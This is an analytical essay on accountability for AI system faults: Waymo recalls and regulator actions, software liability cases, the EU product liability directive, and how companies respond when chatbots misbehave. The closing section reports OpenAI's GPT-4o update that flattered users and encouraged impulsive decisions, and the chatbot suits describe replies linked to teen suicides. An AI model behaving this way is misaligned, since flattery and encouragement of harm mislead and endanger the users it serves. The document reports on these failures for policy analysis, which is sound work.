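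The incident on 12 January shows that a car can still break the law even when a repair works. Waymo had changed the software so that getting out of a bus's way no longer took priority over staying still. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it drove on only after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. Almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance at school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. The NTSB is still investigating. It can recommend safety changes, but it can't impose fines or order a recall.

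This violation took place at about 7:55 a.m., so suspending service during the school run would have prevented it, even if no one knew the cause. The suspension would also have sent Waymo's passengers to other vehicles, many with human drivers, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. Whether children would have been safer depends on how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each pass stopped buses.

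Austin's school district records about 7,000 illegal passes of stopped school buses a year, or some 194 per school week. As a rough comparison, Waymo's cars made 1.4 a week in autumn 2025, about 0.7% of the weekly total. They did better than the average driver if they made up more than 0.7% of the traffic meeting stopped buses, and worse if they made up less. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus, which would settle the question, but neither has published the answer.

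### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. In the query, it will assess whether that remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The public summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district. NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the fix, but the public counts up to mid-January put most violations before the end of the update, so NHTSA must have many incidents that those counts leave out. The additional incidents could come from later months,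 other cities or Waymo's own logs.

Without the total or the dates, "most" is hard to interpret. The period after the repair may simply be longer than the period before it. As a rough guide, there were 13 school weeks between mid-August 2025 and the end of the update. If the cars met the same number of stopped buses each week, the share of incidents after the repair would depend on when NHTSA's records end:

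| End of the incident records | School weeks after the repair | Share after the repair if the failure rate stayed the same | Share if the failure rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2026 | 6 | 32% | 19% |
| End of March 2026 | 15 | 54% | 37% |
| Early November 2026 | 35 | 73% | 57% |

If the records run until November, most of the incidents could fall after the repair even if the repair halved the failure rate. If the records end in mid-January, a majority after the repair would mean the cars were passing buses more than twice as often as before, or that someone had become much better at finding the incidents.

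Fleet growth would increase the share of incidents after the repair, because more cars meet more buses, and closer attention from schools and reporters would also increase it. NHTSA's definition is also broader than a traffic citation. It includes cars that pass while a bus is only starting to extend its stop arm, and any allegation that Waymo knows of. But the agency asked for incidents going back three years, and including the earlier years would lower the share after the repair, so a majority would be more worrying than the table suggests.

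Waymo answered that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. Excluding the summer holidays, that period includes about 20 school weeks, in which Austin alone would have recorded around 28 violations at the autumn 2025 rate. If Waymo's statement is complete, chance can't explain the difference. The cause could be a change in the software, the instructions to remote assistants, the cars' routes or the way the district issues tickets.

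NHTSA and Waymo could both be right. Most of the later incidents may have happened between November 2025 and March 2026, before Waymo made a further change that worked. If so, the recall remedy was inadequate even though the cars now behave well, and NHTSA would have good reason to require Waymo to add the later change to the recall. The agency can check this by plotting failures per encounter for each software version, using data that Waymo's logs should contain.

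### Construction zones on freeways

The freeway problems began in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

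Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. It said the software may have failed to recognise a construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second possible cause resembles the fault at school buses, where the software prioritised getting out of a bus's way over staying still, because in both cases a sensible aim was applied at the wrong moment.

NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 17 June and listed the remedy as still under development, although Waymo had begun updating cars the day before. The update improved the software's recognition of construction zones, changed its priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, 37 days after the restriction, and every car had the update by 29 June.

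The problem returned in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

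The three months without a reported incident were weaker evidence that the repair had worked than they may have seemed. Waymo's two recalls give dates or counts for 24 incidents, and 15 of those happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Clustering like this is expected from a correlated error, so a test of the repair should count different closures instead of miles driven.

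The new incidents don't prove that the June update failed. The June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, the older of the two in service, and its description of the defect mentioned only construction zones. The November recall includes the sixth generation and covers closed freeway lanes more generally. If newer cars caused some of the autumn incidents, or if the lanes were closed for a reason other than construction, the June update might not have applied to them. Knowing the software version and location for each of the 11 incidents would help establish whether the update failed or didn't apply.

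### California's restriction and the November recalls

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, two days after the last three incidents. The ban covers both its commercial and driverless-testing permits, MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports. A DMV spokesman called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard", citing repeated entries into construction zones with workers present. The restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

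The DMV's order treats the problem partly as individual misconduct and partly as a product defect. Losing permission to drive is a familiar penalty for a human driver, but the DMV applied it to every car because any of them might share the fault. It also kept the restriction narrow, so the cars could continue on city streets.

California's permit order applied only in that state, but it led Waymo to stop using freeways everywhere, including in three other states, within a week, by 17 November. Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars in Texas run the same kind of software as those in California, so Waymo would have found it hard to defend continuing there what California had just called an imminent hazard.

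On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One concerns the closed lanes. Its only remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways, and Waymo was still working on a permanent repair at the end of November. The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November, four days before its car tried to pass the police roadblock. The roadblock incident shows how narrow a repair can be, but it doesn't show that the update failed, because the update dealt with intersections. A person who had just learned to obey a police officer at an intersection would probably not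 need a separate lesson for the freeway.

Keeping the cars off freeways removes the danger at once, but it also prevents Waymo from seeing how the repair performs in normal service. Waymo will have to rely on simulation, closed tracks and supervised driving before it asks the DMV to lift the restriction, and the first freeway trips after that will also test the repair.

### Why the vehicle counts differ

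News reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls covered. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, one report put the number at 3,871. That is the number in the June freeway recall, and the reporter probably took it from there. Rivers, citing the new recall documents, gives 4,488. The two figures cover different groups of cars at different times, as do the counts in Waymo's other recalls.

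| Action | Vehicles | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation cars capable of driverless operation, with the affected software |
| Flooded-road recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth- and sixth-generation cars |
| First freeway recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway operation |
| School-bus recall query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Cars in NHTSA's review of the December remedy |
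| Two recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation cars |

The November recalls cover 617 more cars than the June recall. Some of these are sixth-generation cars that June's recall left out, and others may be new. The recall query covers 172 fewer cars than the original school-bus recall, possibly because Waymo has retired some of them. The best guide to growth is the two counts that include both generations, which suggest that the fleet grew by about 18% between spring and November. If the cars' behaviour had not changed, that growth could explain a modest rise in incidents, but not the return of a problem after three months without one.

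NHTSA's notice about the flooded-road recall shows that Waymo limited service while engineers worked on the software, as it did on freeways. It tightened its weather restrictions and changed the cars' maps. Waymo was unwilling to limit service during school hours in Austin. Morning and afternoon school runs overlap with busy periods for a taxi company, so the restriction may have cost more, or Waymo may have trusted its November update. The Austin school district could ask for a restriction but could not force one by withdrawing a permit.

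### Separating the effect of fines from that of recalls

The fines were probably too small to change Waymo's behaviour. The school bus fines could total $11,700, about as much as Waymo's parking fines in San Francisco in an average week between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. The citations mattered more as evidence, because they gave NHTSA a count of violations that didn't depend on Waymo's reporting.

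The effect of the recalls is harder to identify, because Waymo had repaired the school-bus fault before it filed the first recall, and its own committee had restricted freeway driving before the second. The recalls did put the faults, dates and repairs on record, and NHTSA could later hold the company to what it had written. The possibility of a recall may also have made Waymo act sooner, but so may the video from Atlanta, the risk of a lawsuit or the company's wish to enter new cities. The DMV's restriction has the clearest effect in this record. Waymo had kept using freeways through at least eight incidents that autumn, and withdrew from them nationwide only after the order.

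A proper test would need a comparison fleet with the same fault that was subject to citations but not recalls, or recalls but not citations, and no such fleet exists. A smaller comparison is possible because the school-bus update was installed gradually, so updated and older cars were driving at the same time for 12 days. At Austin's recorded rate, there would have been only two or three violations in the city in that period, too few to compare. But the cars met many more stopped buses than they passed, and the logs would show whether updated cars were less likely to start moving too early. This could show whether the update worked, but not whether a fine or an investigation had made Waymo write it.

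### Crash rates beside the violations

Waymo has defended its record by comparing it with that of human drivers. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when the company announced the school-bus recall, it said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. That is about 92% fewer. By September 2026 it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes. If these figures are right, the fleet prevents many injuries.

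Waymo reported no collisions from the faults involving school buses or closed lanes, so the figures contain almost no information about either fault and can't show whether the repairs worked.

Those comparisons do include one crash near a school. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened a separate investigation. The agency described no stopped school bus, so a perfect record at stop arms or the recall update might not have prevented the crash. Waymo's comparisons average over all its driving, most of which is not near a school bus. To judge how safe the cars are around children, NHTSA would need figures for driving near schools, including crashes, illegal passes and the number of times the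 cars encountered children or buses.

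## Compensating the injured and the record of software liability

Fines go to a public authority and recalls repair vehicles, so a person hurt by an AI system must seek compensation separately, from an insurer or by suing. This often works after a car crash, because drivers carry insurance and courts know how to handle the claims. Victims of faulty software outside cars have had much less success, and for decades software makers paid little for their mistakes.

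### Why software makers seldom paid

Most software comes with a licence that excludes or limits the maker's liability. Narayanan and Potkewitz (2024) observe in *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* that companies offer nearly all consumer contracts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and that people online have for decades given up rights such as a jury trial by clicking to accept terms.

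American courts have often enforced these terms, even for serious faults. In 1993 a construction company called Mortenson prepared a bid with a program from Timberline Software, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline had already found the bug and sent a corrected version to some other customers. The Washington Supreme Court nonetheless held in 2000 that Mortenson could recover no more than the price of the licence, because the terms packed with the disks set that limit.

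A software licence doesn't bind people who never accepted it, but their claims are usually subject to the economic loss rule. Under this rule, a claimant generally can't use tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, to recover a financial loss unless someone was injured or property other than the faulty product was damaged. Courts reason that businesses can divide financial risks by contract, and that one mistake can cost so many people money that liability would have no limit. Since most software faults cause people to lose money or time without injuring them, the rule excludes most potential claims.

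Claimants have also had to persuade courts that software is a product at all, because courts developed manufacturers' liability without proof of carelessness for physical goods. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two readers of a mushroom guide who had sued its publisher after needing liver transplants. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested in passing that software might be. In 2020 another appeals court held that a tool that scores defendants for pretrial release was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially and because it gave judges information and guidance.

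None of these obstacles matters much when software drives a car, because the car is plainly a product, crashes cause physical injuries, and a pedestrian has not signed a contract.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon security software. The update crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's count in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but many were at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but its customers had to repair many of the machines by hand.

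This fault had a specific location, unlike a fault in a learned policy. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of the software was written to take 21 inputs, but another supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every earlier file accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. The new file required a particular value there, so the software tried to read it, went past the end of its list and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases had all accepted any value in that position, and its checking program was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 inputs would be supplied.

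The crashes were almost perfectly correlated, because any computer with the affected software would crash when it loaded the file. A realistic test on one machine would reveal such a fault, but releasing it everywhere at once is extremely expensive. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of these computers first and checked the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It now releases such files in stages and lets customers choose when to install them, though delaying a security update gives attackers more time.

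Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. Delta Air Lines says it lost $550 million after cancelling 7,000 flights, though it saved $50 million on fuel. Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia, and in May 2025 a judge let it try to prove gross negligence (Stempel, 2025, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*). Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer.

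Delta originally brought a product-defect claim as well but withdrew it before the ruling, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. The judge did not accept Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule, and wrote that two sophisticated businesses could have contracted around it. The remaining claims mainly allege misconduct. Delta accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence and of computer trespass, saying that CrowdStrike installed the update even though Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates.

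The contract also limits each side's liability and excludes indirect losses, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to stay in the "single-digit millions", which would be less than 2% of Delta's net loss. Courts are often reluctant to let a contract excuse gross negligence, so whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or made an ordinary mistake could change the damages by hundreds of millions of dollars. In March 2026 the two companies were still exchanging evidence.

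Delta's passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, but they and other airlines' passengers did no better. Several sued over hotel bills, new tickets and lost wages, and one also reported chest pains and anxiety. In *del Rio v. CrowdStrike, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the case under a 1978 law that stops states from regulating airline services. It reasoned that if security companies were liable for delayed flights, they would charge airlines more. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal in May without giving reasons. The passengers then asked the full court to reconsider, according to *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026). The airline law wouldn't block a hospital patient's claim, so the decision doesn't protect software makers in general.

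A shareholder suit alleging that CrowdStrike had concealed inadequate testing also failed (Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026)). CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts filed in March 2026, reports about $178 million in expenses from the outage over two financial years, after insurance. Much of that went on lawyers and other professionals. CrowdStrike's settlement offers to customers were too small to matter to the accounts, and insurance will cover them entirely. The $178 million excludes the incentives the company gave customers to stay.

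As with a fine that is too low, a company that pays only part of the harm will take too few precautions. If it pays a share k of the harm H from a failure that has a chance u of happening each year, a precaution costing B per year saves it money only if

B < kuH

Suppose that H is $5.4 billion, u is 1% and k is 3%. Society should spend up to $54 million a year to prevent the failure, but the company saves money only if prevention costs less than $1.6 million a year. Losing customers raises the company's real share, and CrowdStrike adopted staged releases before any court had ordered it to pay anything. But a company can't count on every competitor reacting that way, especially to faults that attract less attention.

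There is also a reasonable case for limiting liability between businesses. CrowdStrike's revenue in the financial year before the outage was about $3.1 billion, so full liability for the Fortune 500's losses would probably have bankrupted it and left many customers unpaid. Customers can also reduce their own losses. Delta took five days to recover, while American and United were almost back to normal within three. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's ageing systems and said it had refused their help. If Delta could be compensated for every dollar it lost, it would have less reason to prepare for the next outage.

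This argument doesn't apply to a stranded passenger, who could neither negotiate the contract nor improve the airline's computers. Insurance may not cover companies' losses either. United's insurer has denied owing the airline anything for the outage, arguing that others have already compensated United, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

### Toyota's throttle software

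In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway when her 2005 Toyota Camry sped up and crashed. She suffered serious injuries and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Her lawyers blamed the software that controlled the throttle, and in October 2013 a jury agreed.

Michael Barr, a software engineer who had spent more than a year studying Toyota's code in a guarded room, testified for Bookout and for Schwarz's family. He told the jury that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle, leaving the throttle open, and that Toyota's safety checks would not always detect this. Philip Koopman, who would later propose the "computer driver" standard, testified that the code had more than 10,000 global variables. Many parts of a program can change a global variable, which makes errors hard to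 trace, so good practice in safety software is to have almost none.

Neither expert could prove this had happened in Bookout's car, because such a failure need not leave a trace. Their case was circumstantial. They showed that the software could fail in this way and that its developers had ignored precautions other engineers considered basic. NASA engineers who studied Toyota's electronics for NHTSA had reported in 2011 that they found no electronic cause of large unintended acceleration, though they said this did not prove that none existed.

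The jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family, and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Within two months it had begun negotiations over hundreds of other injury claims. In March 2014 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to resolve a federal criminal investigation, but the investigation concerned misleading statements about floor mats and sticking pedals, not software.

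A claimant against the developer of a learned policy would need different evidence, because nobody can count the global variables in a set of trained numbers or find where the throttle task dies. Records of training and testing could serve the same purpose. They might show, for example, that the developer never tested the car around school buses, or that it released the car after it had failed. The claimant would also have an advantage over Bookout, because a driverless car's logs record what the software did, so the two sides are less likely to spend years arguing over which pedal the driver pressed.

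### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible.

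News reports give the verdict as either $329 million, the total award, or $243 million, Tesla's share. The jury valued the two claimants' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's third is $42.6 million, which Insurance Journal divides into $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee, who bore the rest of the responsibility, had already settled. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement.

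The claimants pleaded a defect and proposed three safer designs. They said Tesla could have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, monitored their attention with a camera, or made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla answered that McGee was solely to blame because he had kept his foot on the accelerator and overridden the car's controls. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 didn't expect any of the three features. It also argues that automatic braking for objects beside the road would have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there.

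The objection to automatic braking is fair, and NHTSA has received many complaints about that problem. It is much harder to argue that the industry couldn't have built the other two designs in 2019, because General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. It is less clear whether either feature would have prevented this crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator himself. The claimants answer that he would have paid more attention to the road if the car hadn't let him rely on Autopilot there.

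Although the case was about a defect, punitive damages for Tesla's own conduct make up 82% of what it owes. One justification for punitive damages is that most victims never win anything. Tesla owes a total of about 5.7 times its share of the compensation, so it would pay for all the harm if about one comparable victim in six won a claim. The jury did not make this calculation, and Tesla denies that it showed reckless disregard for life.

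A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would reduce Tesla's bill to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

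Tesla has since settled other cases, including one in September 2026, on confidential terms, over a 2023 crash in California. A Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and injuring his brother. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and had allowed a claim that Tesla misrepresented what Autopilot could do. Settlements pay victims sooner, but when the terms are secret, other drivers and regulators learn less about the fault.

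### Suits over chatbots, and a bill in Congress

Chatbots have revived the question of whether software is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose service lets people chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of effective age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution. Google also remained a defendant, partly because Garcia alleged that it had supplied a component of the system.

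Conway's distinction works well for age checks, which are separate from anything the characters write. It is harder to apply to the model's replies. If a character encourages a child to hurt himself, a court could call the reply either an expressed idea or the result of training that the developer could have done differently. The same model weights produce every reply, so a court can't separate design from expression by inspecting the weights. It could instead ask whether the developer could feasibly have prevented such replies without suppressing much else.

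No appeals court has reviewed the ruling, which assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, pleading both defective design and negligence. Pleading both is sensible for a claimant who doesn't yet know whether the company's records will show a poor design or careless decisions by its staff. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025.

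In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products. Injured people, as well as federal and state attorneys general, could sue developers in federal court for a defective design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise. A company that deploys someone else's system could also be liable, for instance if it substantially changed the system. The bill would stop developers from using contract terms to waive these rights, as the term that defeated Mortenson's claim did. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse in early January 2027, when Durbin retires from the Senate, unless Congress passes it first.

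### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has already extended its product liability rules to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It covers software whether it comes in a device or over the internet, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A company that develops software, including an AI system, counts as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU*.

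A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product's ability to keep learning after release affects that safety. Therefore, if a developer designed its system to learn from users, it can't easily blame dangerous behaviour on what the system learned from them.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. The new directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software or updates under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a fault arrived with a later update, as Waymo says its school-bus fault did, the company would still be liable even if the car was safe when it left the factory.

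The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, though the disclosure must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

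The presumption for complex products could be the most important one for learned systems, and businesses are uneasy about it. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that speakers at a March 2026 meeting held by the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, warned that countries might apply the directive inconsistently. The forum wants the European Commission to explain how courts should use the presumptions. Nobody yet knows how much evidence will make a defect "likely", though replays in which the car fails 95 times out of 100 surely should be enough.

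A manufacturer can still avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover while the product was under its control. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a developer that skipped ordinary simulation couldn't use the defence for a fault the simulation would have revealed. It is debatable whether the defence covers a fault that appears in one situation in ten million, since testers had the means to find it but no practical way of knowing where to look. Countries may withhold this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old rules.

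The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of personal data. Only individuals can claim, and a company can't exclude its liability to them by contract. The directive still doesn't cover purely financial loss. Delta would recover nothing under these rules, and neither would passengers whose only losses were hotel bills, so the directive would not cover most of the losses from another CrowdStrike outage.

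Each member state has to write the rules into its own law. By summer 2026, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so and 12 more countries had draft laws, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts there have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but this may not allow them to create a new presumption.

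### Who has to prove what

Proving a defect in a learned system can be difficult even with full access to the records. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) worked through hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They assumed that the company handed over its documentation, training data and logs, but found that an expert could still struggle to show what caused the harm, because these systems rely on statistical patterns and can behave unpredictably in new conditions. The researchers concluded that the law should ease the victim's burden of proof.

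A claim based on a negligent act can avoid much of this, but how much depends on whose act it is. Delta has to show that people at CrowdStrike were grossly careless, which requires evidence of what they did and knew. Under the computer-driver proposal, a court would look only at how the computer drove.

| | Design defect, typical US rule | Careless act by the company | Careless driving by the software (proposed) | EU directive |
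|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must show | A feasible safer design would have reduced the risk | Staff failed to take reasonable care | A careful human would have driven differently | Less safety than people are entitled to expect, or facts that support a presumption |
| Link to the injury | The safer design would have prevented or reduced it | Reasonable care would have prevented it | The bad driving caused it | The defect caused it, with presumptions in some cases |
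| Most useful evidence | Expert tests, earlier versions, competitors' systems | Emails, test records, release decisions | Driving logs and video | Test results and records disclosed by court order |
| Company's likely answer | The alternative is worse overall | It followed good practice | A careful human would have done the same | No one could have discovered the defect |

Suppose a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus and injures a child. Under the computer-driver proposal, a video would prove most of the family's case. In an American defect claim, the family would have to point to a safer design, such as an earlier software release. Under the EU directive, the family could argue that driving past the bus was an obvious malfunction. If the court agreed, the company would have to prove that the car wasn't defective.

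The advantage can reverse with a chatbot. The traffic code and a century of court decisions define careful driving, but no comparable standard exists for a companion chatbot that talks to a teenager for hours every night. A harmed child's family may find it easier to show that the developer left out a feasible safeguard than to establish what a careful human would have written in each message.

### Does liability make products safer?

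Liability could make companies more careful or make them give up useful products. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore looked for both effects in a 1993 study of American manufacturers, using liability insurance data from the early 1980s. They compared companies' liability costs with their research spending as a share of sales. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised this share by about 15%. The effect turned negative only where liability costs were very high. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were redesigning products to avoid defect claims.

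The study measured research and new products, not injuries, and companies with dangerous products may do more research for other reasons. In 2010, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reviewed research on private aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine and found no good evidence that liability had reduced accidents. They argued that regulation and the fear of losing customers already make producers of widely sold goods careful, and that legal expenses are about as large as the compensation victims receive. Their argument is weaker for bystanders, who aren't customers, and for AI systems that no regulator tests before release.

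Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a case in which liability did discourage innovation. Around 1990, jaw implants made by Vitek, a small company, began to fail in large numbers. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent heavily on lawyers. It and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

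Galasso and Luo, who published their results in 2022, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990:

effect = (implants after − implants before) − (other devices after − other devices before)

Implant patents fell by about 36% after subtracting the change in patents for other devices, which removes trends that affected the whole industry. Patents for the polymers didn't fall significantly, since suppliers had many other customers. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects suppliers of implant materials from most such claims.

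A developer that rents out a general AI model resembles DuPont in some ways. If a small company builds a medical adviser on the model and it harms someone, the victim will want to sue the developer, which has more money. A developer that earned little from medical uses might then forbid them, and useful products would disappear along with dangerous ones. But DuPont could do almost nothing to make a jaw implant safer, while a developer can retrain its model and often has the logs needed to find out what went wrong. Developer liability is more likely to have the effect Galasso and Luo found when the failure depends on one operator's settings.

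Software makers have paid so little for their faults that, on Viscusi and Moore's evidence, legislators could probably raise their liability substantially before innovation suffered. But that evidence comes from manufactured products, which mostly fail one at a time. It is harder to apply to software, where one error can affect many users at once and could cost more in a year than the developer is worth. Legislators could keep full liability for ordinary failures and spread the rare enormous loss more widely. American law does this for nuclear power by requiring each plant to carry insurance and all plants to contribute to a common fund after a major accident.

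## Responding when a chatbot or AI agent misbehaves

A court can take years to decide who is liable for a chatbot's fault, but the company that runs the chatbot can often stop the fault within days. It can restrict a feature, return to an earlier version, retrain the model or withdraw it. Restricting a feature is usually quickest, but does not change what the model has learned. Returning to an earlier version works even if nobody understands the fault, but users lose the newer version's other improvements. Retraining takes longer and needs more testing. Withdrawing the model stops the fault, but users lose the model's useful functions too.

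### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. The model writes replies, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

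A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let A be a reply's score on the main signal, B its score on the new signals and w the weight of the new signals, so that

total score = (1 − w)A + wB

Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 on A and 0.4 on B, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on A and 0.9 on B. If B has weight w and A has weight 1 − w, training favours the honest reply as long as w is below 0.375. Adding one new signal to B with a weight of 0.2 would leave the honest reply ahead, but adding two would bring w to 0.4 and put the flattering reply ahead. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

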